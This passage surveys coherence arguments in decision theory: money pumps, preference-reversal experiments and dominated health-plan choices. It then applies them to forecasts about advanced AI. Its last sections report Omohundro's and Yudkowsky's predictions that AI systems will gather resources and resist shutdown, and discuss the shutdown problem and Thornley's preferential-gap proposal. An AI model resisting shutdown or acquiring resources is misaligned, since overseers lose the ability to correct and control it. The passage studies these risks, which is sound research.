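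Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded that we can judge choices consistent or inconsistent only by reference to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. For example, a guest who cares about manners and one who cares only about fruit could make the same three dessert choices, but only the second would have cyclic preferences.

### The twitching robot

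Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, extends the problem from single choices to everything an agent ever does. Let h be the history of the world so far and a an action. Define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent scores 1 at every step, the highest possible score, so it maximises expected utility. This is true of a robot that constantly twitches and of an agent that always takes the action whose name begins with "A". Shah notes that the construction is not new, and uses it to argue against the claim that an intelligent AI system must pursue goals.

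The construction needs a small change if an agent's actions affect how long it keeps running. Suppose the robot's battery lasts for ten twitches, giving a total score of 10. If the robot plugged itself in before twitching, it would lose one point but might then gain hundreds. Twitching becomes optimal again if we stop awarding points after the first action that differs from what the robot actually does.

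A simpler version works in a world without chance. It gives a utility of 1 to the history that the agent actually produces and 0 to every other history. On this scale, the pizza customer who paid a penny and got back the original slice did as well as possible, while keeping the slice and all ten pennies would have scored 0. The customer's plan is no longer dominated, because the customer no longer cares about having more pennies.

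Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem still has content, because it constrains how an agent with given preferences over outcomes chooses between gambles. But Shah points out that if the world contains no chance, the axioms require little more than transitivity, and we can always rank the history that happened above those that didn't.

An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes maximises expected utility whatever it does, however coarsely outcomes are divided. So to rule out any behaviour, a coherence argument needs a premise that the agent prefers some outcomes to others, as well as a limit on how finely outcomes may be divided.

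### Limiting what one may care about

Broome's solution is to restrict which preferences are rational. David Hume held that someone could prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger without going against reason. Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) distinguishes extreme Humeans, who think that no preferences are irrational, from moderate Humeans, who think that no single preference is irrational but that some combinations are, such as cycles.

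Broome argues that the moderate position is unstable. If Maurice may care about any difference between outcomes, including a difference in the menu, then transitivity never rules out any of his choices. Broome suggests two ways to prevent this:

- count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them;
- allow any distinction, but require people to be indifferent where nothing justifies a preference.

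A moderate Humean can't accept the second, because it makes some single preferences irrational. Broome thinks the first is no easier for a Humean to accept.

Gustafsson adopts a similar principle, that two outcomes are the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. Suppose Maurice prefers mountaineering even to "home, when the alternative was Rome". His ranking of the four outcomes then contains a cycle that no series of offers can exploit. Gustafsson argues that Maurice may care about being a coward but not about the menu as such, so we should call the outcome "home, without being a coward". Maurice could face a choice between that and mountaineering, perhaps because an injury gave him a good excuse to stay home, so the pump is possible again. If Maurice would stay home in that case, he has no cycle and the principle doesn't count against him.

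One technical objection is that sameness is transitive but required indifference may not be. Rationality might seem to require the coffee drinker to be indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, which would make all three cups the same outcome. Gustafsson answers, as he did about the self-torturer's dial, that the drinker can tell adjacent cups apart indirectly, so rationality doesn't require indifference between them.

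A more serious difficulty is deciding which differences matter. Mamou takes Broome's first proposal to imply that Maurice's two ways of staying home are the same outcome, which would make him irrational. Gustafsson thinks Maurice may care about the difference in cowardice. They disagree about whether looking like a coward is worth minding, and no consistency requirement can settle that. Gustafsson's defence of money pumps needs other judgements of this kind, for example that it is irrational to care about one's plan for its own sake. He acknowledges that such limits depart from a purely formal decision theory, which does not restrict what people may prefer.

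The limits can still be fairly weak. Almost everyone would agree that a customer has no reason to value a slice of pizza more because it arrived after exactly three swaps. It is less obvious that Mr. S. is mistaken to dislike having paid for what he could have kept, yet much of the argument against cyclic preferences depends on treating that dislike as a mistake.

### Asking what the agent does care about

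James Dreier proposed a test that doesn't condemn any single preference. We ask Maurice whether he would prefer "home, when the alternative was Rome" to mountaineering. He can answer even though he will never face that choice. If he says yes, his choices reflect a real concern about the alternatives. If he didn't notice the cycle, or noticed it and didn't care, his preferences are irrational.

Mamou objects that this question can give the wrong result. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers mountaineering to staying home, and she loves Rome even more. But if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed home, she gets homesick. Nothing suggests that she prefers any kind of staying home to mountaineering, so she fails the test even though her choices make sense. Dreier could ask about every such comparison instead of just one,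 but then people would need preferences about a great many choices they could never face in order to count as rational.

Mamou answers that decision theory already assumes that a description of a choice includes everything relevant to the agent. Determining whether a particular description does so requires a separate theory. A moderate Humean can therefore reject some descriptions of Maurice's choice as inaccurate without calling any of his preferences irrational.

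In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) answers Shah in a similar way. She imagines two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying their conversation, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but only the second couple has a conflict that might later lead them to drive off.

Her other example is an automated assistant that buys someone a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than they had at $5. The assistant's choices would be consistent with a utility function that ranks this exact series of purchases highest. But if it actually wants better memberships and lower prices and weighs them inconsistently, it has wasted a dollar a week by its own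 standards.

This seems the right reply to the claim that coherence rules nothing out. In Shah's construction, an observer makes up a utility function to fit the behaviour, and the agent need not have anything like it. Coherence rules out combinations of concerns and choices, even if it rules out no choices on their own. The pizza customer who cares only about toppings and pennies is still incoherent, even though somebody else might have valued the swaps.

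But if we accept this reply, we can no longer identify an incoherent agent just by watching it, because we also need to know what it cares about. An agent that sincerely cares about the menu counts as coherent, however strange that concern is. A robot that only twitches may have no preferences at all, in which case, as Shah notes, it hardly makes sense to talk of exploiting it.

### Choosing the list of goods in advance

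*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* avoids most of these questions by naming the goods before looking at the choices. Alice wants apples and oranges, and Robert wants to save lives. Once the list is fixed, nobody can explain away a loss of three apples by saying that Alice enjoyed the trades. In the essay, she may prefer some apples to others if she says so at the start.

The same method works for whole states of the world if we compare only how things stand at the end. By that comparison, someone who flies to Paris for a week and comes home has paid two airfares to end up where they started. Grace jokes that the airline could boast of having money-pumped them. The traveller wanted the week in Paris, which a description of how things stand at the end leaves out. The mother who tossed a coin for the treat raises the same problem, because "Abigail has the treat" omits whether Benjamin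 had a fair chance.

Shah accepts that coherence arguments become more interesting when utility depends only on such snapshots, but sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utility would. We can't conclude from a list of goods that an agent is irrational unless the agent cares about those goods and nothing else that its choices affect. This condition is easiest to defend when someone sets the goal for a particular purpose. A hospital that exists to save lives has wasted money if it could have saved more people with the same budget, even if its administrator liked the decision for other reasons.

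### Valuing the feeling of certainty

Allais's preferences are a harder test because people do have feelings about risk. In the version of the problem with the two-penny switch, someone prefers $1M for certain to a 90% chance of $5M, but prefers a 45% chance of $5M to a 50% chance of $1M. They might say they value the feeling of certainty. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* grants that such feelings matter but holds that they don't fit expected utility theory, which uses probabilities only to weight outcomes.

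The two preferences fit expected utility if we count the comfort of certainty as part of the outcome. Suppose the utilities of $0, $1M and $5M are 0, 1 and 2, and this comfort adds c to the utility of the guaranteed $1M. The first choice is then between 1 + c and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the second is between 0.5 and 0.9. Both preferences maximise expected utility if c is more than 0.8.

The essay's main objection is that that number is too large. The choice it describes lasts one minute, so a minute of comfort would have to be worth more than 80% as much as the first million. The essay accepts that someone buying a stuffed animal might reasonably care most about how the decision feels, but treats this as doubtful when millions of dollars or people's lives are at stake.

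Regret is a better candidate because it can last for years. Suppose that ending up with nothing after turning down a sure million has a utility of −d instead of 0. The gamble's expected utility is then 1.8 − 0.1d, so the person prefers the sure million if d is more than 8. Such a person would pay to have the switch glued in place at B before the coin toss. They could then never turn down a sure million, so the payment isn't wasted, because it protects them from regret.

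Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, call this approach the redefinition strategy. According to Schwarz, they think it "utterly unpractical" to model regret this way. Schwarz would still prefer to keep the simple expected utility rule and constrain the utility function. He notes that Pettigrew has restated Buchak's theory of risk in this form, but accepts that for some purposes it may be more convenient to define utility over material goods alone and change the rule.

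What counts as an outcome affects whether a coherence argument applies. If outcomes include only money, a person with Allais's preferences violates independence, and a money pump can exploit them. If outcomes also include regret, the same person may satisfy every axiom. To call them irrational, we would then have to argue that nobody should mind regret that much.

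## How people choose when their preferences can be exploited

Coherence arguments concern what rationality requires, but their defenders often also make assumptions about people, such as that they will recognise a dominated choice as a mistake or that losing money will teach them to choose differently. Experiments can test these assumptions. Most experiments use money because almost everyone prefers more of it to less, so subjects can't easily say that they cared about something else.

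### Two decisions on one page

In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to make two decisions at once. Rabin and Weizsäcker, in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, repeated the experiment with these options:

- Decision 1: a sure gain of £2.40 (A), or a 25% chance of gaining £10 (B).
- Decision 2: a sure loss of £7.50 (C), or a 75% chance of losing £10 (D).

In the original experiment, 60% of subjects chose A and D for small real stakes, and 73% did so for large imaginary ones. Together, A and D give a 25% chance of gaining £2.40 and a 75% chance of losing £7.60, while B and C give the same chances of gaining £2.50 and losing £7.50. Choosing A and D therefore means giving up 10 pence for nothing.

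Rabin and Weizsäcker tested 190 people, mostly students, in a London laboratory and surveyed a representative sample of Americans. Some subjects made two decisions separately, while others chose from the four possible combinations, with the totals worked out for them.

| Place and stakes | Presentation | Subjects | Chose A and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, small and real | Two decisions | 53 | 28% |
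| London, small and imaginary | Two decisions | 44 | 34% |
| London, large and imaginary | Two decisions | 48 | 54% |
| London, small and real | Four combinations | 45 | 0% |
| US, large and imaginary | Two decisions | 88 | 66% |
| US, large and imaginary | Four combinations | 86 | 6% |

Almost nobody chose A and D when they could see the totals. This suggests that people accept dominance as a standard and hadn't noticed they were violating it, whereas many people stand by Allais's choices on reflection. The one exception was another of the survey's examples, in which 29% of people who could see the totals still chose a dominated combination that cost them $50 on average. Rabin and Weizsäcker have no good explanation for this.

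People tend to avoid risks when they stand to gain and take them when they stand to lose, which explains why A and D are popular. But choosing both is a mistake whatever the reason. Adding £10 to each of D's possible results turns it into B, so the two carry the same risk. Someone who chooses A gives up 10 pence on average to avoid this risk. They then take the same risk by choosing D, though avoiding it with C would have cost them nothing on average. If they chose B and C instead, they would face the same risk with 10 pence more.

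Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that almost anyone who judges gambles one at a time can choose a dominated combination. The only exceptions are people who would give up the same amount to avoid a given risk even if we added a fixed sum to all its outcomes. Suppose someone's utility is the square root of the pounds they win in each decision. They prefer a sure £30 to a coin toss for £100 or nothing, because √30 is about 5.5 and the toss has an expected utility of 5. They also prefer a coin toss for £100 or £200 to a sure £140, by about 12.1 to 11.8. Together, these choices give them an even chance of £130 or £230. The opposite choices would have given them an even chance of £140 or £240.

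This person maximises expected utility in each decision and still makes dominated choices, so satisfying the four axioms one decision at a time doesn't prevent them. To avoid such choices, the person would have to apply their utility function to the total. The bus passenger avoided this mistake by refusing to judge two wagers separately, a refusal that had seemed to be a problem for Dutch book arguments.

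Rabin and Weizsäcker estimate that people made about 89% of the survey's decisions one at a time, and that education and mathematical skill made little difference. In *Revealing choice bracketing*, Ellis and Freeman (2020) used a test that doesn't require knowing what subjects like. For 85–100% of subjects, they could reject the hypothesis that the subject fully combined their decisions. These studies don't measure how much people lose in everyday life, since people can make dominated choices often but lose little each time.

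### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on another

In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported an inconsistency between choices and prices. One pair of bets that experimenters often used was:

- a safe bet, with a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise a loss of $1;
- a long shot, with an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise a loss of $1.50.

When people are offered a safe bet and a long shot, each worth about $3.85 on average, many choose the safe bet but ask a higher price for the long shot. This pattern is called preference reversal. Someone who chooses the safe bet but would sell it for $3 and the long shot for $5 seems to have cyclic preferences. They prefer the safe bet to the long shot, find the long shot as good as $5, prefer $5 to $3, and find $3 as good as the safe bet.

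The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this finding in 1979. They paid one group a fixed $7 and let the other group play one of its decisions for real money. When subjects chose the safe bet, their prices contradicted that choice 56% of the time in the first group and 70% in the second. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, points out that the second group also chose the safe bet less often, so these reversals made up a slightly smaller share of all its choices (26%, compared with 29% in the first group). Real stakes didn't remove the effect, but it isn't clear that they made it stronger. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, in *Preference Reversals*, later re-examined the data and concluded that stable preferences plus random error can explain people's behaviour when the incentives reward honest answers.

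Most reversals probably don't come from cyclic preferences. In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman also asked people to choose between each bet and a fixed sum of money. In 620 reversals, this sum lay between the person's two prices, and only 10% of these involved a cycle of choices. In about two thirds, the person preferred the sum to both bets, although they had priced the long shot above it. These people had overpriced the long shot, perhaps because they started from the $16 prize and didn't adjust enough for the odds.

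Some people do make cyclic choices. In experiments published in 1989 and 1991, Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden had 576 people choose between two bets and between each bet and a sure sum. Of 1,856 sets of three choices, 13.9% formed the cycle that corresponds to the usual reversal and 2.9% formed the opposite cycle. A theory in which people try to avoid regret predicts this imbalance. One might expect carelessness alone to produce both cycles about equally often, although some models of random error also produce an imbalance.

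### Running the pump on real people

Decision Research's *Interview Conducted by Dr. Sarah Lichtenstein* is a May 1968 recording of a student who had chosen a safe bet over a long shot three times but had priced the safe bet at 400 points and the long shot at 550. In the transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, she sells him the long shot for 550 points, swaps it for the safe bet, and buys the safe bet from him for 401, which leaves him 149 points down. He agrees that his answers are inconsistent, but he still prefers the safe bet, and he feels that cutting his price for the long shot to 399 just to look rational would misstate what it is worth to him.

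Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, used a money pump to take real money from subjects whose preferences reversed. Subjects started with $7, then priced the bets in six pairs and chose one bet from each pair. They knew that the experimenter could make any trade that matched their answers, but not that these trades would include a money pump. The experimenter ran the pump once for each reversal, meaning a pair in which the subject had chosen the bet they priced lower. Subjects then answered all the questions again. According to Braga, the average number of reversals per person fell from 2.42 to 1.60, compared with a fall from 1.89 to 1.68 in a group without the pump. Losing money reduced reversals, but about two thirds of them remained.

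In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) showed 83 subjects one pair of bets at a time. The subjects knew that they might have to make any trade that matched their answers. With the first pair, 29 of them showed a preference reversal. The experimenters took money from these subjects through trades that matched their answers, then asked about the same pair again, repeating this until the answers were consistent. This took 1.7 rounds on average. Only five of the 29 reversed with the second pair, and none did with the third.

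People clearly learn fast from a visible, immediate loss. What they learn is less clear, because they can stop the pump just by giving consistent answers. In a 2003 experiment, Todd Cherry, Thomas Crocker and Jason Shogren found that the lesson carried over to imaginary lotteries for experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear, and that people mainly responded by lowering their prices for long shots. This makes sense if those prices were the mistake. Cherry and Shogren later found similar effects when they only explained money pumps with hypothetical examples, so the argument can change people's answers even if they lose nothing.

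People may not learn the same lesson in everyday markets. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, note that people rarely meet an obvious money pump outside the laboratory, except in confidence tricks. People probably avoid these by following simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers, rather than by having consistent preferences. In their experiment, subjects traded repeatedly in markets where nobody exploited inconsistent answers. The gap between subjects' buying and selling prices shrank with experience, but preference reversals did not become less common.

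Cox and Grether, in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, found fewer reversals over a series of auctions. But Loomes and colleagues point out that subjects in those auctions moved their prices towards the ones they had seen in earlier rounds. That could make reversals rarer without making anyone's preferences more coherent.

### Cycles in a shopping basket

Economists can also look for cycles in ordinary purchases. Suppose apples cost $2 and oranges $1 one week, and Alice buys 4 apples and 1 orange for $9. The next week the prices are swapped, and she buys 1 apple and 4 oranges, again for $9. Each week she could have bought the other week's basket for $6. If she prefers more fruit to less and her tastes haven't changed, her purchases imply that she strictly prefers each basket to the other.

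A shopper's purchases form a cycle if they can be put in some order where, each time the shopper bought a basket, they could have afforded the next one, with the last basket leading back to the first and money to spare at least once. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of purchases contains no such cycle if and only if there is a utility function that increases with the amount of every good and that each purchase maximises within its budget.

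Passing this test doesn't show that a shopper has complete preferences, because a shopper with preferential gaps can buy things without creating a cycle. It doesn't show that they satisfy stronger axioms either. Caradonna and Chambers (2025), in *Revealed Invariant Preference*, describe someone who prefers wine today to socks today, socks tomorrow to wine in two days, and socks in two days to wine tomorrow. These preferences contain no cycle. But if delaying both gifts equally should never change which one the person prefers, they must also prefer wine tomorrow to socks tomorrow and wine in two days to socks in two days, which creates a cycle.

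Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, measure how serious a cycle is by how much money an exploiter could extract. If the shopper buys baskets x₁, …, xₙ at prices p₁, …, pₙ, and xₙ₊₁ means x₁, the money-pump index is

[p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + … + pₙ·(xₙ − xₙ₊₁)] / [p₁·x₁ + … + pₙ·xₙ],

where p·x is the cost of basket x at prices p. Alice could have saved $3 each week by buying the other basket, so her index is 6/18, or a third of what she spent. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality*, also defend the extractable sum as a measure of how far a consumer departs from maximising utility. A practical drawback is that the average index over all of a household's cycles is very hard to compute for large sets of data, as Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*,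 show.

Echenique and colleagues applied the index to two years of food purchases by 494 American households. They found cycles in the purchases of 396 households, but the index was typically only about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 a month. The recorded prices left out coupons, and the resulting errors could account for all the cycles, so the researchers could not reject the hypothesis that the households were rational. But their test rarely rejects that hypothesis, and changes in taste or in stocks of food at home could also affect the results. The $12.80 measures inconsistency, not money the households lost, since no exploiter was trading with them.

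The index was higher for older, poorer and less educated households. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman gave more than a thousand Dutch adults 25 choices about how to divide a budget between two accounts, only one of which would pay out. They measured each person's consistency by how much the budgets would have to shrink to remove every cycle. People whose consistency was one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more household wealth, and differences in income and education didn't explain this. Consistent people may make better financial decisions, but the correlation doesn't establish that cycles made the others poorer.

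### Health plans and lives saved

Dominated choices can be expensive even when nobody is trying to exploit the person choosing. In *Choose to Lose* (2017), Saurabh Bhargava, George Loewenstein and Justin Sydnor examined the health plans that 23,894 employees of an American company chose. The plans differed only in their premiums and in how they shared costs. Each had a deductible, the amount an employee pays before the insurance starts to pay. Many plans with low deductibles cost more in extra premiums than they could ever save. For example, if cutting the deductible by $500 adds $600 to the premium, the employee loses at least $100 however ill they get.

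Most employees chose a dominated plan, and the average excess cost was equal to 24% of their premiums. Low-income employees were more likely to choose one, and most employees who did hadn't switched to a better plan the next year. Unlike Chu and Chu's subjects, the employees had no experimenter to point out the loss. In follow-up experiments, people chose dominated plans mainly because they didn't understand health insurance. Choosing a dominated plan is therefore weak evidence of incoherent preferences, because someone who misunderstands a deductible can still have consistent preferences about money and health.

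Governments and companies also make the kind of mistake that Robert, the hospital administrator, was trying to avoid. In 1996, Tammy Tengs and John Graham compared 185 ways of saving lives in the United States, including medical treatments and safety rules. The country spent about $21 billion a year on these measures, which prevented about 57,000 deaths a year. Tengs and Graham estimated that the same money could prevent about 60,000 more if it went to the most cost-effective measures.

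This estimate counts only lives saved, but a government may also care about fairness or who caused the danger. Even if all the waste is real, no single person chose this pattern of spending. Separate agencies, hospitals and firms controlled parts of it, and each could have spent its own budget consistently while valuing a life at a different rate from the others.

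## Predicting the behaviour of advanced AI from coherence

Many people have exploitable preferences but are rarely exploited. Some researchers predict that sufficiently capable AI systems, by contrast, won't accept dominated results and will therefore behave like expected utility maximisers. This is a prediction about how such systems will behave, not a claim about what rationality requires of them.

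### From a norm to a forecast

Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, considered AI systems that can understand and change their own design. Such a system needs space, time, matter and energy to achieve its goals, whatever they are. Omohundro called a flaw that wastes these resources a vulnerability, and cyclic preferences are one example. A system that finds a vulnerability in itself has a reason to remove it, so Omohundro expected systems of every design to end up maximising expected utility.

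He once watched a bird attack its reflection in a car bumper for hours, and it came back every day for a month. If such bumpers had been common while the species was evolving, birds that ignored them would have had more offspring. But evolution removes only the flaws that matter in situations animals meet, whereas a self-improving system would look for its flaws in advance.

Omohundro derived four "drives" from this picture: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. A chess program cannot win games once someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if its programmer never considered the possibility. The drives follow only for goals that more resources or longer survival would help achieve, and Omohundro accepted that an explicit goal could override them.

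Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also wrote *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, gave the forecast a broader basis in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. The system need not redesign itself or know any decision theory. Its programmers might notice that it pays for taxi rides in a circle, or a training process might reward it less for doing so. Either way, the waste gets removed because it is waste. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

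1. An agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose dominated options.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not choose dominated options.
3. So we will be able to represent sufficiently advanced AI systems as maximising expected utility.

People who make this argument usually add that such systems will pursue goals, gather resources and resist being shut down.

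The forecast avoids some of the objections to money pumps. Hedden may be right that someone can be pumped without being irrational, but a developer would still want to fix a system that kept losing money. But the forecast can't rely on preferential invulnerability, the principle that condemns preferences for what they would lead to in any possible situation, because there is little pressure on anyone to prevent a loss that will almost certainly never happen.

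Yudkowsky predicts only that humans won't be able to identify in advance any large violation of coherence that an advanced system will commit. He doesn't predict perfect coherence, because it takes too much computation. Suppose a system gives a theorem a probability of 30%. When asked how likely it is that the theorem and a certain lemma are both true, it answers 60% because the lemma suggests a proof, although the two together can't be more likely than the theorem alone. He reasons that if we could work out that a violation was coming, the system could too, and it would remove any violation that caused a large enough loss to matter.

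Arbital also lists ways in which this prediction could fail. Some violations of coherence might do the system no harm, so nothing would remove them. Developers might also get a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on a lot of hardware, without the kind of optimisation that removes waste. Yudkowsky gave a 75% probability that any AI system powerful enough to threaten human survival will have been through strong, general optimisation. The entry advises against any safety plan that would fail catastrophically if advanced systems turned out not to be coherent.

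*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) raises a further objection to Omohundro's mechanism. It argues that a system able to improve itself would have reason to fear the result, just as humans have reason to fear AI systems more capable than they are. If so, the system might not remove its own vulnerabilities. The objection doesn't apply to Yudkowsky's version, in which developers can remove them.

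### Are there any coherence theorems?

Writers on AI had often said that "coherence theorems" establish the first premise. In 2023 Thornley argued that no such theorems exist. He went through the results these writers usually cite and found that none derives expected utility maximisation from the avoidance of dominated options alone.

| Result | Concerns dominated options? | Why it doesn't establish the premise |
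|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern; Savage; Bolker and Jeffrey | No | They show that preferences satisfying certain axioms have a representation |
| Cox's theorem | No | It shows that degrees of belief satisfying certain axioms behave like probabilities |
| Dutch book theorems | Yes | They constrain credences, not preferences |
| Wald's complete class theorem | Yes | It assumes complete and transitive preferences within each state |

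Omohundro had tried to fill the gap in an appendix to his paper, by deriving von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem from the absence of vulnerabilities instead of from axioms. Thornley objects that Omohundro overlooks completeness, and so assumes that an agent without cyclic preferences must rank all its options. The proof also leaves out continuity, and for gambles it relies on Green's argument, which assumes every axiom except independence.

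Gustafsson's money-pump arguments include one for completeness, which targets preferential gaps. But this argument supports a prediction about advanced AI systems only if they won't follow Thornley's rule about options they have turned down, and Thornley sees no reason to assume that they won't.

Shah replied that every theorem has assumptions, and offered a small coherence theorem of his own. Suppose an agent has a fixed price for switching from any state of the world to any other, which is negative if the agent would have to be paid to switch. Nobody can pump the agent for money if the prices around every loop add up to zero or less. Suppose the pizza customer would pay a penny to exchange mushroom for pineapple, and another to exchange pineapple for onion. To avoid being pumped, the customer must demand at least twopence to go from onion back to mushroom. In general, an agent that can't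 be pumped and would pay for each of two successive switches won't switch back to the starting state for free.

As Shah says, the set-up already assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every switch. It also makes the price depend only on the two states involved, which excludes an agent whose prices depend on what it has already turned down. Thornley accepts that this is a theorem but notes that it rules out only cycles. It doesn't require the customer to pay to go straight from mushroom to onion, as transitivity would.

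By the end of the exchange they agreed on nearly everything except terminology. Both accept that avoiding dominated choices doesn't by itself imply expected utility maximization, and that coherence theorems alone are not enough to argue that AI is dangerous. Shah thinks it unreasonable to expect an informal description of a theorem to list every assumption. That is fair in general, but completeness is the assumption in dispute here, and a reader who hears only that "coherence theorems" exist can't tell that they assume it.

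### Two attempts to state one exactly

*Let's look for coherence theorems* turns the first premise into a precise conjecture about a game. A single player with perfect memory takes infinitely many turns. A hidden state, fixed at the start, contains all the uncertainty, including the results of any dice. The player receives information about this state on each turn, and the outcome depends on the state and the player's actions. The player's preferences need only partially order the outcomes, so the player may be unable to compare some of them. The conjecture is that every undominated strategy maximises expected utility for some probability function over the states and some utility function that respects the player's preferences.

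The counterexample is the game in which a player may refuse to guess any number, and it works only if random choices are forbidden. According to the essay, Wald's theorem proves the conjecture for one-turn games. The proof must assume a finite number of options, since otherwise the player could name any number in a single move and the counterexample would still apply. The author doesn't know whether the conjecture holds for games with a fixed maximum length, which seem closest to the problems a real system would face.

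Wentworth and Lorell considered a simpler case in *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024). At each time step up to a final time T, the agent observes the state of the world and acts, and the state and action together completely determine the next state. The agent cares only about the state at T.

Suppose a robot can move between any two rooms of a house in one step, but always stays where it is. If staying is optimal, the kitchen must be at least as good as the hall, because a robot that starts in the kitchen could move to the hall. By the same reasoning, the hall must be at least as good as the kitchen, because a robot could also start in the hall. This applies to every pair of rooms, so staying put is optimal only if all the rooms are equally good.

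In general, suppose that at some time the robot would go to room A rather than room B from one place, and to B rather than A from another. If its policy is optimal, the best final state it can reach from A must be exactly as good as the best it can reach from B. Each such inconsistency therefore gives an equation between the values of two final states. If the equations connect all the final states, the policy is optimal only for an agent that doesn't care which one it reaches; otherwise, some other set of values makes the policy optimal.

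This answers part of Shah's argument that any behaviour maximises some utility function. His construction rewards the twitching robot for each twitch, whereas in Wentworth and Lorell's setup nothing before T has value. They conclude that coherence is a nontrivial constraint when an agent acts now to influence something much later. They also note that their proof needs no trades or exploiters and extends to policies that are only nearly optimal.

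But the theorem includes no uncertainty about the current state, so it can't derive probabilities. It doesn't address preferential gaps either. A robot that couldn't compare any two rooms would lose nothing it cared about by staying put. The theorem shows that no interesting utility function fits the robot's choices, but not that the robot has accepted a dominated result. In that respect it resembles a representation theorem.

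### From coherence to goals

Even if we could represent all advanced systems as maximising expected utility, we might still not know how any of them would behave. The twitching robot, for example, is coherent but has none of Omohundro's drives.

Grace accepts that this is logically true, but thinks a forecast depends on what is likely, and coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. Suppose a system will sometimes give ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen. If something makes it more consistent, it will probably settle on a rate of about twelve. It is much less likely to come to value one exact sequence of trades. It will also waste less, and so get more of what it already wanted. Grace compares an incoherent system to a company that cycles through three chief executives, each of whom undoes the others' policies.

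The strength of this pressure is unknown. Humans have been under it for hundreds of thousands of years and still make Allais's choices. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) sets out what must be true before a system will reform itself. The system must be able to detect the inconsistency and change its preferences, and the risk of loss must be large enough to deserve attention. The system must also treat the loss as a reason to change its preferences, rather than conclude that losing the money was fine because each exchange was an improvement.

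In a later discussion, Grace and Shah found that they had been talking about different steps of the argument. Both accept that a system with weak, conflicting goals has a reason to become more consistent in pursuing them. Shah objected to the earlier step, from being intelligent to having goals at all, which coherence arguments don't support.

A common reply is that training supplies the goals. If developers reward a system for the results it achieves, a strategy that wastes resources going in circles will score badly, and the system won't keep any preference for going in circles. This is a good reason to expect such a system to care about results, and Shah himself has come to think goal-directed systems are more likely as this kind of training has succeeded. But the reason comes from how people build AI, and coherence adds only that the system won't pursue those results in self-defeating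 ways.

### Is coherence worth the cost?

The philosopher Adam Bales argued in 2023 that the second premise is false too. Immunity to money pumps is worth having only if somebody is likely to run one, and running one usually requires knowing the system's preferences and controlling something it wants. Immunity also gives no protection against most of the ways people are exploited. Someone with perfectly coherent preferences can still fall for a fraud or give in to a threat.

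Making a system immune to dominated choices also takes effort that developers could instead spend on teaching it about finance, which might save it more money. And for a system with detailed beliefs about the world, always acting as though it maximised expected utility may take more computation than any computer could perform.

Bales describes another drawback that arises when a system designs its own successor. Suppose the system has the same cyclic preferences as the pizza customer, including a preference for mushroom over onion. To remove the cycle, it might make the successor prefer onion to mushroom. The successor would then pay to replace mushroom with onion, which the original system considers worse. So a system with cyclic preferences may not want a coherent successor.

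Bales also points to company boards. Two of three directors may prefer plan X to Y, two may prefer Y to Z, and two may prefer Z to X, so majority voting produces a cycle even though each director's ranking is transitive. Boards keep voting this way in competitive markets. This shows successful organisations can tolerate exploitable preferences, but it is weak evidence about AI, because nobody can retrain a board the way a developer can retrain a model.

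He concludes that developers and competition will probably push AI systems towards coherence, mostly in situations they often meet, and that useful predictions also require knowing what the systems are likely to want. This is close to Yudkowsky's hedged version, which had already dropped the claim of perfect coherence. If a simple rule stops preferential gaps from causing losses, they are the kind of harmless violation that Arbital listed as a loophole, and we have no reason to expect training to remove them.

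### An agent with no preference about being shut down

This matters for the design of AI systems because an agent like Omohundro's chess program would have reason to resist being shut down. In 2015, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, looked for a way to make an agent both useful and willing to let people shut it down, and found no satisfactory one. Thornley thinks they failed because they considered only agents with complete preferences. A useful agent of that kind will often prefer that its shutdown button be pressed, or prefer that it not be, and either preference gives it a reason to interfere with the button. Thornley proposes giving the agent a preferential gap between being shut down early and being shut down late, while letting it have ordinary preferences among the things it could do in a given length of time. A slightly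 better result after a late shutdown would then not make the agent prefer the late shutdown, just as an extra dollar doesn't make someone prefer the egg to the wedding album. The agent must also not spend resources on changing the chances of an early shutdown.

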